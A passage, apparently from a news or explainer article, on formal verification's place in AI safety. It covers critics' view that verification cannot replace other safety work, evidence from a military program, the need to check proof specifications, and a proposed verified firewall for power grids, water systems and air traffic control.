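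The change brings the program closer to what its critics already accepted. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verified software but argues that it cannot replace other work on AI safety. Good evidence shows that verification makes systems harder to attack. In an earlier US military research program, verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a helicopter that carried people.

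Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions. Ammann therefore wants tools that help people examine them. Someone who receives a proof also needs a reason to believe that it is about the system in front of them.

Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration is a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A proof could certify that the firewall's code blocks every message its rules forbid. Engineers would still have to make sure that the rules forbid the right messages, that the installed code is the code the proof covers, and that no connection bypasses the firewall.
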